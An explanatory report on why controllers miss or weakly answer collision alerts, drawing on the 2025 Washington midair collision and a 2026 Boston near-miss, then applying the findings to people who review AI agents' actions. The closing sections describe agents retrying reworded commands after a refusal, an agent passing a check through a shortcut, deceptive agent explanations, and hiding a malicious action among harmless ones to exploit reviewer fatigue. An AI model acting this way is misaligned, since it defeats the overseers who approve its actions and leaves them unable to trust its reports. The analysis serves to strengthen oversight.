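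The FAA also had software that could have spread out the arrivals by giving each aircraft a time to reach a certain point. According to the NTSB, the software had been installed for 10 to 12 years at the facility that directs approaches to the airport, but the FAA had not activated it before the accident. The FAA attributed this to budget constraints and other priorities.

Splitting the controller's two positions would have been a more immediate way to reduce his workload. Under the tower's procedures, helicopter control "should normally be de-combined" from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays, which included the time of the accident. An earlier version had used the words "must be open". On the day of the accident, a separate controller worked the helicopter position for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes. The NTSB found that enough staff were available that evening to split the positions. Three certified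 controllers were on a break.

With two controllers, one would have had the seven airplanes and the other the five helicopters. The pair formula gives 21 pairs of airplanes and 10 pairs of helicopters, a total of 31, compared with 66 before the split. But that total leaves out the 35 pairs of one airplane and one helicopter, and the collision involved one of these. Somebody still has to watch those pairs after the split.

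At Reagan National, that job belonged to the helicopter controller, who had to keep helicopters clear of arriving and departing airplanes. By this count, the helicopter controller would have had 45 pairs to watch, about a third fewer than the 66 that one controller had. The larger benefit would have been talking to only five aircraft. A drawback is that the two controllers have to coordinate. Some controllers at the tower preferred to combine the positions in light traffic, when they felt one person could form a better picture of the whole situation.

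The supervisor was responsible for deciding whether to split the positions, and he did not think it necessary. He recalled that the tower had been working "one helicopter at a time", although five helicopters were on the controller's frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. On a scale of one to five, he rated the complexity of the traffic two. The controller rated it three or four, and the assistant controller rated it four.

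The supervisor's mistake may have had more to do with tiredness from long monitoring than with a heavy workload. He had worked for more than four hours in various positions, including more than two hours as supervisor before the collision. Homendy cites an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) in a simulated control room, in which people took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, after more than 90 minutes on the task. The NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert because of his long time on position and his complacency, but it inferred this from his hours and his account, as nobody measured his alertness.

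Adding staff or reducing traffic can go too far, because a person who watches for a long time with little to do may become slow to notice a hazard. Misses could therefore be common in very light traffic as well as very heavy traffic. An assessor who compares only average and busy periods would not see this. Checking quiet periods separately, and recording how long each person had been on duty, would help.

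### What the controller did about the alert

The conflict alert began only 26 seconds before the collision, although such software usually looks two minutes ahead. The airliner's turn probably explains the short warning. It was turning left towards runway 33 four seconds before the alert began, so a straight projection of its earlier path might not have shown a collision. However, the software at Reagan National used three methods to find conflicts, and the NTSB does not specify which one triggered this alert.

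When the alert began, the controller was finishing an exchange with the medical helicopter, which was about 16 miles to the west. He spoke to the army helicopter about six seconds later, so he did not ignore the conflict. He asked whether the crew could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key, which blocked most of that instruction.

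FAA rules required a stronger response. A controller who recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close must immediately issue a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a way to avoid it. An example in the rules begins "Traffic Alert", places the other aircraft at 12 o'clock and one mile, and advises the pilot to turn left immediately. The controller gave neither crew such an alert.

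The controller asked his question without telling the helicopter crew where to look. His instruction to pass behind the airliner would have helped only if they were watching the right aircraft. The airliner's crew could hear him speaking to the helicopter, but he never told them where it was. Their TCAS announced "Traffic. Traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but the system does not give instructions to climb or descend (resolution advisories) at such a low altitude.

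Workload is a plausible reason for the controller's choice. Homendy points out that asking whether a crew can see another aircraft takes less mental effort than working out its direction and distance and choosing a safe manoeuvre. Asking was also the routine way of handling helicopters at the airport. The controller had approved visual separation for the same two aircraft less than two minutes earlier, and the method had worked many times before. Habit and workload would both have led him to say the same thing, so we cannot tell from the recording how much each contributed.

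The NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted in time if the controller had given them a proper safety alert. A rough calculation suggests that there was barely enough time. The controller first mentioned the conflict 20 seconds before the collision. If a safety alert took five seconds to say and the airliner's crew took another five to react, ten seconds would have remained. At the standard TCAS climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the airliner would have gained 250 feet in that time. The real gain would have been smaller, because the airliner was descending to land and would have needed some of those seconds to start climbing. But aircraft collide only if they are within a few tens of feet of each other vertically, so even a modest change of path might have prevented the collision.

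Warning both crews would also have given the controller two chances to get a warning through. The airliner used a different radio frequency from the helicopter, so pressing the microphone key in the helicopter could not have blocked a warning to the airliner.

According to the radar data, the alert stopped seven seconds before the collision, which killed 67 people, and started again as the aircraft hit. An assessor who took the end of an alert as evidence that someone had resolved the conflict would have recorded this one as a success.

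In the risk formula, this accident counts as an action that did not work rather than as a non-response. If an assessor counts every reply to an alert as effective, a facility where controllers often give weak replies will look safe. An assessor could avoid this error by checking whether the controller told at least one crew to do something that would separate the aircraft, and whether that crew heard it.

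Two other people in the tower could have helped. The assistant controller's duties included warning the controller about conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert. The NTSB concluded that she should have watched the aircraft and left the notes until the traffic eased. The supervisor later could not recall the alert.

### What the NTSB counted as the cause

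The NTSB's report does not list an ignored alert among the causes. The investigators listed the design of the airspace first. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed the route regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The investigators also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

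The NTSB also named the tower's workload as a cause. It found that combining positions had given the tower team too much to do, and that the tower had no process for assessing risks as they arose. As a result, the team lost track of the situation, put tasks in the wrong order, gave inadequate traffic information and issued no safety alerts. Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude. The contributing factors included traffic density, in the form of an unsustainable arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling practices.

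In its press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB linked the high workload to both poorer monitoring of conflicts and the lack of timely safety alerts. This supports the view that workload can weaken several steps in a controller's response. It may delay the controller in noticing a conflict, then leave less capacity to choose a good response.

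The investigation provides good evidence of how workload can contribute to an accident, but not of how much it raises the risk. The tower had presumably handled similar traffic on many evenings without a collision. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate, but said only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a better and earlier warning. Even with that warning, the instructor pilot could still have looked at the wrong airplane.

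The evidence for the cry-wolf effect in this accident is weaker still. In the half hour before the collision, a conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, although the same alert sometimes continued across more than one transmission. Wilson described desensitisation to such frequent alerts as a concern, but the NTSB did not list it as a cause. The controller replied quickly and showed no sign of dismissing this alert as another false one.

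### The near-collision in Boston

On 20 June 2026, two airliners came within 670 feet of each other in Boston. By the time the tower's alarm sounded, responding to it could no longer have made much difference. *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026), a CNN article, describes the NTSB's preliminary findings. The controller had cleared a Delta flight to land behind a small plane. Just over a minute later, he cleared an American Airlines flight to take off on a runway that crossed Delta's.

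The American crew began to roll but stopped after eight seconds because of an error message in the cockpit. They checked their systems, decided the message was a false alarm and set off again 23 seconds later. The delay upset the timing of the two flights, which were now heading for the intersection together. Delta's pilots saw the danger and abandoned their landing. The American pilots saw the other airplane moving out of their way and continued their takeoff. The two flights were carrying 318 people.

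The controller had seen the American flight start to roll and had then watched the small plane to make sure it got out of Delta's way. By the time the collision alarm sounded in the tower, Delta's pilots had already begun to avoid the other airplane. He told investigators that the alarm had confused him because the small plane was clearing the runway as he expected. He normally tilted a paper strip to remind himself that he had cleared a flight for takeoff, but the American flight's strip was not tilted. He radioed the American crew to ask where they were going, and a pilot replied that the controller had cleared them to take off.

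A simple count might record the Boston alarm as unanswered, or as answered with a question, like the one in Washington. But the Washington controller spoke 20 seconds before the collision, when a clear instruction could still have helped, whereas the Boston pilots had started to solve the problem before the alarm alerted the controller to it. Training controllers to answer alarms faster would not have helped the Boston controller much, but an earlier alarm or a more reliable reminder might have.

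The alarm was also the only automated warning of the conflict that anyone reported receiving. Neither crew received a cockpit collision warning, and runway lights that could have stopped the American flight did not come on again until Delta was on its final approach. In Washington, too, the airliner's collision avoidance system (TCAS) gave no instruction because of the low altitude. Calculations that rely on TCAS to correct for a controller's mistakes therefore do not apply to conflicts on or near the runway, where traffic is often densest.

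Cooper does not report how many other aircraft the controller was handling, so there is no basis yet for blaming traffic density. Attending to the wrong airplane for half a minute can be dangerous even when only three are involved. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to determine a probable cause, and its findings on the controller's workload could change how an assessor should classify the case.

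## Choosing a remedy

As the Boston case suggests, a remedy has to match the reason people did not act, and each one can fail in its own way:

| Cause | Remedy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts are false or useless | Better data and algorithms, a higher threshold, suppression | The system misses or silences more real hazards |
| Alerts are hard to notice, rank or tell apart | Graded urgency, distinct sounds, better placement | A more intrusive alert disrupts other work |
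| People do not know the procedure or carry it out poorly | Training and feedback | The effect fades, or the real fault was in the equipment |
| People respond too late or too weakly | Automatic execution | The automation carries out a wrong instruction, or people disconnect it |
| Real hazards are so rare that people stop checking | Test alerts | The tests distract people, or people learn to recognise them |

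If the cause is workload, the remedy is to limit traffic or add staff, as described earlier.

### Removing useless alerts

Correcting faulty data is the best first step, because it need not remove any true alerts. In the West African system that Diack and colleagues studied, combining the position data correctly could have removed about 82% of the alerts without affecting any that involved two aircraft.

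Better algorithms can also wait before alerting controllers to doubtful conflicts. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe the Conflict Probe, a US tool for en route controllers that looks much further ahead than a conflict alert. If two aircraft are certain to conflict, it gives 20 minutes' warning. The warning time shrinks steadily to ten minutes as the probability falls towards zero, so a conflict with a 50% probability would produce an alert 15 minutes ahead. Many doubtful conflicts will have disappeared by then. This method suits distant hazards, but a conflict alert that looks only two minutes ahead leaves little time to wait.

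The minimum warning time should be based on how long people take to respond, including the slower ones. If a controller and a pilot together need 40 seconds in a typical case and more than 70 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases, an alert that leaves 40 seconds will be too late about half the time. Leaving 70 seconds reduces that to 5% but causes more false alarms. Response times should be measured during busy periods, since people may be slower then.

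### When a higher threshold is worth it

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more hazards. Suppose 1,000 hazards arise, and the software detects 980 of them but also gives 10,000 false alarms. Controllers act on 90% of the true alerts, so they respond to 882 hazards. A higher threshold would halve the false alarms to 5,000, but the software would detect only 950 hazards.

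To act on 882 hazards as before, controllers would now have to respond to 92.8% of the true alerts. The change therefore breaks even if their non-response rate on true alerts falls from 10% to about 7.2%. In the notation of the earlier risk formula, where *d* is the share of hazards detected and *q* the share of true alerts without a response, the new rate must be no higher than

*q*₂ = 1 − *d*₁(1 − *q*₁) / *d*₂.

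The chance that an action works is left out because the threshold is assumed not to affect it. If the new setting also delays alerts, that chance will fall and controllers will have to improve more to compensate.

It is uncertain whether controllers would improve enough. The share of alerts that are real would rise from 8.9% to 16%, but in the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded slowly when 25% were real. The reduction in workload is more certain. At 45 seconds per alert, 5,000 fewer false alarms would free more than 60 hours of controllers' time.

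The more true alerts controllers already respond to, the weaker the case for a higher threshold. If they respond to 98% of true alerts, they now act on about 960 hazards. The new software would detect only 950, so they would act on fewer hazards even if they responded to every alert.

The extra 30 missed hazards may be milder than average, since a stricter distance limit first removes alerts for aircraft that would have passed just inside the old limit. An assessor can check this by running recorded traffic through the new settings. Checking whether controllers respond better is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7.2% at the usual 5% significance level, the assessor would need about 1,500 true alerts before the change and another 1,500 after it.

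### Suppression that ends when danger grows

Suppression silences an alert that the controller has already assessed, which is risky because the situation can change afterwards. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin found from incident reports and interviews that controllers sometimes miss hazards after silencing or suspending an alarm.

The display system in US terminal facilities already limits this risk. When a controller suppresses a conflict alert, the sound and flashing stop but the red warning text remains. The suppression ends when the aircraft lose separation. The handbook recommends bringing the alert back sooner, either after a set time or when the danger becomes more urgent, for instance when the predicted loss of separation is 30 seconds away rather than 75.

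However, the handbook makes an exception for aircraft whose pilots have agreed to keep apart by sight. The Washington collision is a strong argument against that exception, because the helicopter's instructor pilot was probably watching the wrong airplane. If the controller had suppressed the alert under it, the alert would not have sounded as the aircraft converged.

Facilities can also create an inhibited area, where the software gives no conflict alerts. According to the handbook, reviewers then formally examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered an alert. If they find a pair that should have had one, the facility removes the inhibited area. This safeguard is useful but slow. If the reviewers choose pairs at random, they have a 20% chance of catching any one wrongly suppressed alert. The chance that they have caught at least one is 49% after three such alerts, and it rises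 above 95% only after 14. An assessor could ask for a full review in the first months, when nobody yet knows whether the area is safe.

### Making alerts easier to act on

A graded alert, unlike the conflict alerts at Reagan National, becomes more prominent as the danger grows. The handbook proposes four levels: immediate danger, a risk that will soon need action, information that may need action, and equipment failure. Controllers have less reason to dismiss the most urgent signal if they rarely hear it.

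The direct evidence for grading comes from cars, where graded collision warnings improved steering control and reduced skids. Air traffic systems had not adopted graded warnings when the handbook was published. Faster responses are not enough, as other studies cited in the handbook show. In simulated driving, warnings that used recognisable everyday sounds produced faster reactions than conventional ones, but also more braking when no collision was imminent. A controller who reacted in the same way might turn an aircraft needlessly.

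Some of the advice on sound and placement is simple to apply:

- Auditory alerts should be at least 10 decibels louder than the background noise, and controllers should not be able to turn them down until they are inaudible.
- Loudspeakers for different alarms should be far enough apart for controllers to tell where each sound comes from.
- Urgent visual alerts belong directly in front of the controller.
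- In a tower, where people move around, several people may need to hear the same alarm.

The advice on pitch is less settled. The handbook recommends frequencies between 500 and 3,000 hertz because people can locate them easily, but it also reports that people have the most difficulty with sounds around 2,000 hertz. Designers should test a proposed sound in the room where controllers will use it.

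The handbook describes its design method, the Signal Design Framework, as validated. Controllers score an alert on 15 properties, such as how noticeable it is and how easily they can suppress it. They then discuss the most important properties in a structured interview. Engineers build a prototype, the controllers score it, and the process repeats until the design is satisfactory.

In the first validation study, controllers used the framework to evaluate the conflict alert and agreed that the framework covered everything important. In the second, a team from the controllers' union helped design an alarm for microbursts, which are sudden, dangerous downdraughts. Another 62 controllers then evaluated the prototype at a national meeting. A third study applied the framework to an alarm for aircraft that leave their assigned path.

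These studies are good evidence that controllers find the method usable and broadly agree on what they want. But the studies relied on controllers' judgement, so they do not establish that the resulting alerts reduce missed hazards. The recommendations on grading, sound and suppression rest on other research, much of it from outside air traffic control.

Hah, Hallman and Williams (2017), in *NextGen Air Traffic Control and Technical Operations Alarms and Alerts Evaluation*, showed proposed alerts to six supervisory controllers and recorded their comments. From this they reached similar recommendations, which were to reserve red for alarms, give each alarm a distinct sound and make the most serious alarms stand out most. They also proposed a realistic experiment to measure response times and errors, which would provide the kind of evidence a costly redesign needs.

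### Training and feedback from recordings

Training suits people who notice an alert but respond incorrectly. In guidance written with EUROCONTROL, IATA asks airlines to check after a resolution advisory whether the crew filed a report, whether their response met the company's limits for time and performance, and whether anyone reviewed the flight data. Michalski and Drozdowski likewise urge airlines to monitor their crews, tell them how they performed and correct problems.

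Airlines are well placed to do this because they have the data recorded on board, which outside researchers usually can't get for commercial and legal reasons. A single pilot receives very few advisories, but an airline that flies 500,000 hours a year would have roughly 70 a year at the rate in Michalski and Drozdowski's radar data. That is enough to reveal a common problem, such as weak responses to climb advisories, which pilots can then practise correcting in the simulator.

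Some experimental evidence supports training. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a simulator connected to a simulated air traffic control system. The pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals to Dallas-Fort Worth and used their own judgement to resolve conflicts. A training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

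In the simulator, the pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. If the average gives each run equal weight, pilots in the other 32% were out of compliance for about a tenth of the advisory on average. Most lapses were therefore probably brief, although a brief lapse at the start of an advisory can use up much of the warning time.

Pilots who respond well to an advisory soon after training may not do so years later. Recurrent training helps, and flight data can show whether the improvement lasts. But if airlines use the data mainly to punish pilots, crews may become less willing to explain what went wrong and why.

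### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

If pilots respond late or weakly even after training, the aircraft can carry out the advisory itself. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from Europe's air traffic modernisation programme SESAR, proposes this for all aircraft with TCAS because pilots often do not respond exactly as the system expects.

Airbus already offers such a function, described in *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, a reference article last revised in 2022. If the autopilot is on, it changes the aircraft's vertical speed to the one TCAS requires, plus 200 feet a minute for a climb or descent. The manoeuvre begins within three to five seconds, with an acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g. When the conflict ends, the autopilot takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew selected. If the pilots are flying by hand, the display guides them through the manoeuvre.

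The automatic response is not always faster than the ideal pilot response that TCAS assumes. From level flight, the ideal pilot would reach a climb of 1,500 feet a minute in about eight seconds, and the Airbus function would do so in about six to ten. The function's main advantage is that it avoids the cases where a pilot hesitates for 20 seconds or forgets to respond.

A SESAR validation study estimated, using models, that automatic responses improved safety significantly if they began within four seconds, whatever the assumptions about how many aircraft had the equipment and how well pilots complied. The result supports a fast automatic response but does not cover the slowest starts that the Airbus function allows.

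In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic execution increased the share of runs with full compliance. But it greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may distrust an instruction that appears to send them towards the other aircraft, and a pilot who disconnects the autopilot may then fly the wrong way.

Other simulator results fit this explanation. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots in an earlier study let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. When they disconnected it, they had generally received confusing guidance from TCAS and conflicting instructions from a controller. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) found better compliance overall, but pilots disconnected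 the function in some of the situations where pilots had previously failed to comply by hand. The average improvement could therefore overstate the reduction in risk, just as a uniform response rate understated the risk in Londner and Moss's simulation.

Automatic execution can also cause problems after the conflict. Pritchett reports that pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using, as well as speed and altitude instructions from the controller that the function had in effect erased. An aircraft that then flies to the wrong altitude could create a new conflict, so crews need to practise the return to normal flight as well as the manoeuvre.

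Results from ordinary flights would be more convincing, but no compliance rates appear to have been published for aircraft with the function. By September 2021, 31% of A320-family aircraft and 33% of A330s were using it. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference in compliance between aircraft families, but they did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it. If 30% of a family's aircraft had the function and always passed the study's test, while the rest passed 55% of the time, the family's average would be about 69%. If fewer aircraft had it, or the benefit were smaller, the effect could easily go unnoticed in samples of this size.

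The main objection to automatic execution is that the aircraft will also carry out a wrong advisory. A pilot might notice that TCAS is using bad altitude data, or that the manoeuvre would lead towards a third aircraft. One reply is that pilots are already required to follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they can still disconnect the autopilot. Under IATA's guidance, the crew must monitor the manoeuvre and take over if the autopilot does not maintain the required vertical speed. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground still take priority.

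Whether pilots' discretion adds safety depends on how often they are right to use it. Suppose they reject half of all wrong advisories but also fail to follow 10% of correct ones, and that following a wrong advisory does as much harm as not following a correct one. Discretion is then better only if more than one advisory in six is wrong. In the US simulations described earlier, when both pilots followed TCAS, near collisions, including any that TCAS caused, fell to 1.6% of the number without it. Wrong advisories therefore seem to be far rarer than one in six, at least when the equipment works.

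The reply is weaker if the design is faulty, because many aircraft could then make the same mistake. The earlier version of TCAS sometimes failed to reverse its instructions when one aircraft did not follow them, and this would still have happened if the other aircraft had complied faster. Automatic execution therefore requires thoroughly tested advisory logic and a crew who know when to intervene.

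### Test alerts

An assessor can insert fictional hazards among real ones to keep operators checking and to measure how many they miss. Airport baggage screening already does this. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. Screeners find out that a threat is fictional only after identifying it. The paper cites a 2005 study by Hofer and Schwaninger as evidence that more frequent and varied threats improve detection.

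Test alerts could help measure how often operators miss hazards when real ones are too rare to provide enough data. If operators miss 30 of 300 realistic tests, their true miss rate on such tests is probably between about 7% and 14%. Tests could also give operators more reason to check alerts when almost all of them are false. If 10 of 110 alerts are real, adding 30 tests that require the same response raises the share worth answering from 9% to 29%, but it also gives the operator 27% more alerts to handle.

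Badea and colleagues tried a different form of the idea, for a future in which automation controls traffic and a person supervises. Sixteen students and staff at a Dutch university watched simulated traffic for 67 minutes and reported anything unusual. Eight of them also had to guide fictional flights, about two at a time, around roughly 11 real ones. The automation then failed, the fictional flights disappeared, and all 16 participants controlled the traffic by hand for 12 minutes.

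The group with fictional flights reported concentrating more, and their activity on the screen changed less abruptly when the automation failed. But they did not react to the failure significantly faster or control the traffic significantly better. Both groups detected all seven anomalies in the traffic, so the experiment could not show whether fictional flights improve detection. Five of the eight people with fictional flights reported anomalies that were not there, compared with one of the eight without. That difference could be due to chance in such small groups, but some participants also found the fictional flights distracting.

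The fictional flights were blue and had a different shape, so participants always knew which ones they were. This made the flights safer and more transparent than the baggage tests, but they could not show how often people miss a hazard they believe is real. Unmarked tests also raise ethical problems, since operators may find them stressful and have no choice about taking part. After many fictional threats, people may also take real ones less seriously.

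Unmarked tests are best suited to work where a mistaken response does little harm and is easy to reverse. A screener who reacts to a fictional weapon causes a short delay, but a controller who reacts to a fictional aircraft might turn a real aircraft into the path of another. Unmarked tests of controllers should therefore be run in a simulator.

### An order of choice

An assessor who has identified more than one cause could work through the remedies in this order:

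1. Repair faulty equipment and data, and make sure people can hear and see the alert.
2. If people have too little time, limit the traffic or add staff before asking them to respond faster.
3. Remove useless alerts, but raise a threshold only if the break-even improvement is realistic, and let suppression lapse when danger grows.
4. If people notice alerts but misjudge their urgency, redesign the signal. If they choose the wrong action, train them and review recordings of their responses.
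5. If the correct action is simple and there is very little time, consider automating it, and check when people disconnect the automation.

Test alerts can accompany any of these remedies where a mistaken response would be harmless. If the miss rate is still too high, a second reviewer is worth considering, provided the two people are unlikely to miss the same hazards.

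## Applying the results to people who review AI systems

People who review AI systems have a job similar to an air traffic controller's. In both jobs, software flags something that may be dangerous, and a person approves, corrects or stops it. Suppose an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, is about to delete a folder from a company's server. A monitoring program gives the action a high risk score and pauses the agent until an engineer decides whether it should go ahead.

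*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and distinguishes it from slower work, in which developers look for faults across many outputs or compliance officers check that an organisation follows its rules. Real-time oversight is the closest to air traffic control, so the aviation evidence is most useful there.

### What happens when the reviewer does nothing

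If a controller ignores a conflict alert, the aircraft keep flying towards each other, but if the engineer ignores the request to delete the folder, the agent waits and the folder is safe. The engineer's dangerous mistake is to approve the request without checking it properly. A count of unanswered flags would not include that mistake, because the engineer did answer. For an approval system like this one, the *q* in the earlier risk formula should be the share of dangerous actions that reviewers approve.

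Other systems let the agent carry on while a flag waits for attention, or flag its work after it has finished. In these systems, ignoring a flag is as dangerous as ignoring an alert in air traffic control. An assessor needs to know what a system does when nobody responds to a flag before deciding which records to count.

Three alerts about the same pair of aircraft give a controller three chances to prevent a collision, but repeated requests from an AI agent can make oversight less safe. If the agent reacts to a refusal by trying a slightly different command, the reviewer has another chance to make a mistake, and one wrong approval is enough to let a dangerous command run. A reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests, independently each time, has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of approving at least one of ten. Stopping the agent after one or two refusals would reduce this risk, as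 would showing the reviewer the agent's earlier requests.

### Controllers and AI reviewers compared

| | Air traffic controllers | People who review AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Formal certification and standard procedures | Varies widely; many are simply the system's users |
| Time to decide | Often two minutes or less | Unlimited if the system waits, perhaps very short if it doesn't |
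| Feedback on errors | Usually quick | Often late or absent |
| Volume | Limited by airspace and runways | Can grow as fast as an organisation adds agents |
| Clarity of the hazard | A set distance between aircraft | Often a matter of judgement |
| The flagged system's own account | Pilots' reports, which radar can partly check | Often a fluent explanation by the system under review |

Many people supervise AI agents only because they use them. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control, because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that a pause button does not help people who can't tell what the agent has done. In their view, people can intervene in time only if they understand the system's limits,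 can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across all the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer. A reviewer who looked only at the result would have approved it.

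Controllers get better feedback than people who review AI systems, because radar shows when two aircraft come too close. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that people trust an AI system more after each satisfactory use, while severe failures are too rare to correct that trust. This is plausible, but their article is a perspective piece without new data.

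Reviewers can also have too much to read. In one test that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, and could check only about 16 such answers in an eight-hour day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. The time budget used earlier for alerts gives a rough estimate of when this will happen.

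Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Three language models labelled the actions as simulated reviewers, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

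That disagreement makes it difficult to calculate a miss rate. Of the 125 actions, 38 needed attention by the pragmatic reviewer's standard and 80 by the cautious reviewer's. If a person stops 36 actions that both reviewers would also have stopped, the miss rate is 5% by the pragmatic standard and 55% by the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree with each other more than these simulated ones did, but an organisation should still settle on a standard before it measures anyone's performance.

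In Washington, the controller took the instructor pilot's word that he could see the airliner. An AI agent can give its reviewer a similar assurance with every request. Passi and Singh cite evidence that an agent's explanations of its actions can be inaccurate, incomplete or deceptive, and advise against relying on them.

### Which aviation results carry over

The methods used to study air traffic controllers apply to AI reviewers better than the numerical results do. Most flags will be false if dangerous actions are rare, so a high approval rate is not in itself a bad sign. An assessor should still judge whether each action was dangerous before looking at what the reviewer did, and check whether a few reviewers account for most of the mistakes.

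Letting people check an alert for themselves probably helps reviewers of AI systems too. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants could look at the underlying data. Ryo, the lead researcher on the biology project, used a similar check on an agent's analysis of how flies walk. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, he knew without reading the agent's log that something had gone wrong. This check is quick and doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, but it can miss an error that shifts every label by one video frame, because the graph can still look plausible.

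An assessor should not assume that AI reviewers will perform as well as air traffic controllers. Controllers have often dealt with a conflict before the alert appears, but a reviewer may first see an action when it is flagged. If the reviewer approves it by mistake, there may be no backup comparable to TCAS. An attacker may also design a dangerous request to look harmless, a problem controllers don't have with aircraft.

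### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan's model shows how sending more actions to a human reviewer could make a system less safe if the reviewer gets tired.

In the model, software gives each action a risk score *s* from 0 to 100. Actions scoring below a threshold *θ* go ahead automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous.

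The penalty is 50 for allowing an action that should be blocked, 5 for allowing one that needs approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to the reviewer. Leaving aside the actions that need approval, the software should ask the reviewer whenever there is more than a 2% chance that an action should be blocked. In such difficult cases, it could rarely be 98% sure that an action was safe. To avoid allowing any dangerous action automatically, it had to send nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer as well.

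That would be a sensible policy if the reviewer never made mistakes. Turan instead assumes that the reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable. At review number *ℓ*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)].

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and only one in five from the 65th onwards. If the software automatically allows *A* of the *D* dangerous actions, the expected share that gets through is

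(*A* + Σ[1 − *r*(*ℓ*)]) / *D*,

where the sum covers the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. Lowering the threshold reduces *A*, but it also gives the reviewer more work and so makes each review less reliable. Turan's simulation gave these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
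|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the safest setting, and about 47 get through if the reviewer sees everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from this assumption. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, and they may recover after a break, but the formula allows for neither. The model therefore gives organisations a good reason to test whether reviewers are overloaded, but they can't use it to work out how many flags are too many.

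The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In the model, harmless actions early in the queue leave the reviewer with less attention for a dangerous one later. If the reviewer started with the highest risk scores, extra low-scoring actions would go to the end of the queue, where they could not affect earlier reviews. Sending more actions would then never let more dangerous actions through. Sorting is not practical when an agent must wait for each answer before continuing, but it is possible when a person reviews a batch of completed work.

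An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, then 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews. The malicious action comes 45th, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If a higher threshold reduces the share sent to 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire. Raising the threshold helps only if the software still flags the malicious action, which a skilled attacker would try to prevent. Limiting the number of requests an agent can make would address the volume of reviews more directly.

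### A simulation of benefit payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a different kind of review, in which an AI system flags possible mistakes by people. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The proposed AI system would compare a caseworker's decision with the documents in the file, and an experienced reviewer would check each flag before the state paid the benefit.

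The payment errors in the simulation come from federal records for 2024, but the flags are invented. The main version assumes that the AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the documents, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they correct 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the detectable errors. One flag in five is false, so these flags would be far more reliable than most alerts that air traffic controllers receive.

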